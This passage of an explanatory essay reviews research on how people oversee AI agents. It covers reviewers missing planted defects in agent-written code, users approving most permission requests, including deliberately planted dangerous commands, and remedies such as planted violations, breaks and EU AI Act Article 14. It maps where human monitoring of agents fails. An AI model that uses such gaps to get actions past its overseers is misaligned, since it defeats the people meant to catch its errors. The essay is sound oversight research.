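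Checking less can be a sensible response to a better system. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) shows this with a mathematical model. As a simple illustration, suppose a correct decision is worth a dollar to a reviewer, and a check that always finds the right answer takes effort she values at 10 cents. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, checking gains her 20 cents on average, so she checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, checking gains her only 5 cents, so she stops, and 5 percent of her decisions are now wrong. The better AI has led to more mistakes, but she is better off, with 95 cents per decision instead of 90. Her choice becomes a problem when someone else bears the losses from those mistakes.

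Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who used 44 CVs to judge which applicants were good enough at maths to interview. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI whose accuracy they knew. The table combines Dell'Acqua's results with accuracy figures that Collins (2024) calculated from them in *Human-AI collaboration*.

| Help | Accuracy of the AI alone | Advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per CV |
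|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| Worse AI | 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about 11 seconds less on each CV than those with the worse one. But they spent nearly as long as recruiters with no AI, and that small difference could be due to chance. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of clicks, barely differed between the groups. So the experiment is better evidence that people work harder when they distrust an AI than that a good AI makes them lazy.

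The difference in accuracy is also uncertain. For the choice of whom to interview, it could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and it was borderline when Dell'Acqua also counted how confident the recruiters were. Collins doubts that the difference would replicate and points out that the recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85 percent if they had always followed it, so their attention did more harm than good on this task. Overriding an agent improves accuracy only if the overseer is right more often than the agent in those cases, which paying attention doesn't guarantee.

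### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people review a coding agent's code. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from the customer's total. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

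Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. In 79 percent of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic check | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Checked for a different problem | 5 |
| Saw evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
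| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In most of the failures, people did some checking. Often they reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to review its own work, but these checks would not necessarily expose the billing defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, the employee could read her page three times for spelling without comparing the 99 percent with the firm's test.

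People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect, partly because the repair itself took time, and 5.8 minutes on the others. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the task not typing (62 percent compared with 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Keystroke logs would therefore be a poor measure of attention.

People also showed signs of complacency. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is tentative, but it suggests that a single success may be enough to restore trust.

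Making an agent's work easier to review may not help people find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked records of an agent's steps and missed small errors with large effects. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

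Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test, in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked their permission before acting, and once in each session the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

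The commands were meant to be obvious, so a high threshold probably doesn't explain so many misses. Most of the testers probably didn't read the request, but some may have read it without understanding the danger, or without caring what happened in a test environment that wasn't their own. The fall from 17 to 5 percent is weaker evidence of fading attention than it appears, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The two figures therefore describe different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automatic check.

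Researchers set up all of these tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks, which leaves a gap between the research and what people do at work.

### Approvals and interruptions in real use

Usage data avoid that problem but don't show which approvals were mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission requests. It also reports that 62 percent of users had at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files.

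A reviewer who approves 97 percent of requests may still be paying attention. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. More tellingly, the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, so people evidently do object in some situations. Plans may be easier to disagree with, though, because they involve matters of taste.

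Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people's habits change with experience. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it at least 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9 percent compared with 5 percent for new users.

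This could mean that experienced users direct their attention better. A developer who clicks "yes" two hundred times a day may notice less than one who lets the agent run and steps in when it takes a wrong turn. The high rejection rate for plans fits this view, since people may be saving their effort for decisions that matter to them.

But interruptions would probably rise even if attention didn't improve. A new user can refuse permission for an action they dislike, whereas someone who has turned off permission requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to misconduct, such as changing their mind. And those who reach 750 sessions may already have been more skilled or more trusting than others when they started.

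At Anthropic, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better agent should need less help, so interventions would have fallen whether users were attentive or complacent.

Researchers could settle the question by planting the same harmful actions in the sessions of new and experienced users and comparing how many each group stops. They would also need to record how quickly people react, because interrupting an agent after it has deleted a customer database is of little use. In the closest evidence so far, from Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated to AI agents were neither better nor worse than others at fixing hidden defects, while people who knew more programming did better. The study had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect of experience with agents.

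### When the machine made the decision

People who instruct a machine can shift blame onto it, and an overseer might similarly blame an agent whose work she approves. If the agent wrote a page and she only clicked "publish", she may feel that the agent decided what the page says. She would then have less reason to check the page, even if she knew that the agent was unreliable.

There is little evidence that people feel less responsible when an agent acts for them. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed worried that letting an agent act on our behalf could make us less responsible for what we do. The researchers argue that users can remain formally responsible for a result without understanding it well enough to exercise that responsibility, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. Dell'Acqua asked the recruiters whether they felt personally responsible for their decisions,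 but the paper's results don't include their answers.

An experiment could separate this effect from complacency. Researchers would give all reviewers the same recommendations with the same stated accuracy, but tell half of them that the recommendations came from a colleague and the other half that they came from an AI. If people check the AI's recommendations less, it can't be because they expect the AI to be more reliable, provided they believe the stated accuracy. Researchers could measure complacency by varying the accuracy while keeping the label the same.

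### Noticing a violation and letting it pass

In a log of approvals, an overseer who missed a violation looks the same as one who saw it and didn't mind. An employer could learn more by stopping her just after she approves a planted violation and asking what the action did. If she can't say, she probably didn't read it properly. If she describes it correctly but sees nothing wrong with it, she may have a lower standard, or she may not know the relevant rule. If she describes it and calls it wrong, her standard hasn't fallen, but she noticed the violation and let it pass, perhaps because of a deadline.

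Her answer might not be honest, since it is less embarrassing to say "I didn't see it" than "I saw it and did nothing". The employer could therefore also vary the effort needed to reject a page, for example by requiring one click in some weeks and a ten-minute form in others. The pages are equally easy to read in both, so if she passes more violations in the weeks with the form, she is probably letting some through knowingly. This isn't conclusive, because she might stop reading carefully once she has decided not to fill in any forms.

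Records of an overseer's behaviour are limited evidence of whether she was paying attention. If she approves a long command half a second after it appears, she can't have read it, but a ten-second pause doesn't prove that she did. Eye tracking has a similar weakness, since Dissanayake and colleagues found no reliable sign in people's eye movements of whether they would fix the defect. In four of the programmers' failures, people recognised a defect but didn't fix it. These cases come closest to letting a violation pass, but the programmers may have tried to fix the defect and failed.

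Not looking can also be a moral choice. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and one said of accepting work unchecked, "I know I am doing it. I know it is not good". Similarly, some people prefer not to find out whether their choice will hurt someone. If the employee suspects that the 99 percent is false and avoids opening the test report, she is more to blame than if she had simply been inattentive.

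### Breaks, planted violations and named reviewers

Telling people to pay attention is the easiest remedy, but it had no effect in Mackworth's experiments. A half-hour break or a telephone call reduced or even eliminated the decline. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second pauses every five minutes markedly reduced it.

Shorter shifts should therefore help people who watch agents continuously. They would help less with approving single commands, because even early in a session Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of the dangerous ones and approved the rest.

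Planted violations can reveal inattention as well as drifting standards. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tell the screener whether she caught them. An employer could similarly mix ten glaring violations a day into an overseer's work, or about 200 a month. If she caught 160, the employer could be fairly confident that her true detection rate was between 74 and 86 percent, and that she wasn't reading everything. The employer would need subtler cases to test her judgement.

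Planted cases also give her feedback, which reduced or eliminated the decline in Mackworth's experiments. The programmers fixed 28 percent of hidden defects before they saw their results from the first three tasks and 51 percent afterwards, although practice may have contributed to the improvement. If vigilance does fade after one correct task, an occasional test won't keep anyone alert for long. But if tests are frequent, overseers may learn to recognise the planted cases and relax about the rest.

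Putting one person's name on each decision might counter the feeling that the machine decided. None of the experiments on reviewing agents varied who was responsible, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Naming a reviewer also does little if she checks the wrong thing. Requiring her to write down which test result supports each number on the page would probably help more, because she couldn't do this without looking at the evidence.

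Employers can also ask overseers for fewer approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends setting limits on what an agent may do without permission so that it consults people only when a decision needs human judgement. This fits the finding that users nearly always approved permission requests but often rejected plans. However, nobody has shown that people catch more violations when they get fewer requests.

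### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

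These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The industry association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Article 14 deals with complacency mainly through awareness and the power to intervene, but the experiments suggest that neither is enough. The programmers knew that the automatic checks were incomplete, and Anthropic's testers could refuse any command. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a firm could give a recruiter training and a stop button without finding out whether she notices when the software is wrong. The firm could test this with planted cases.
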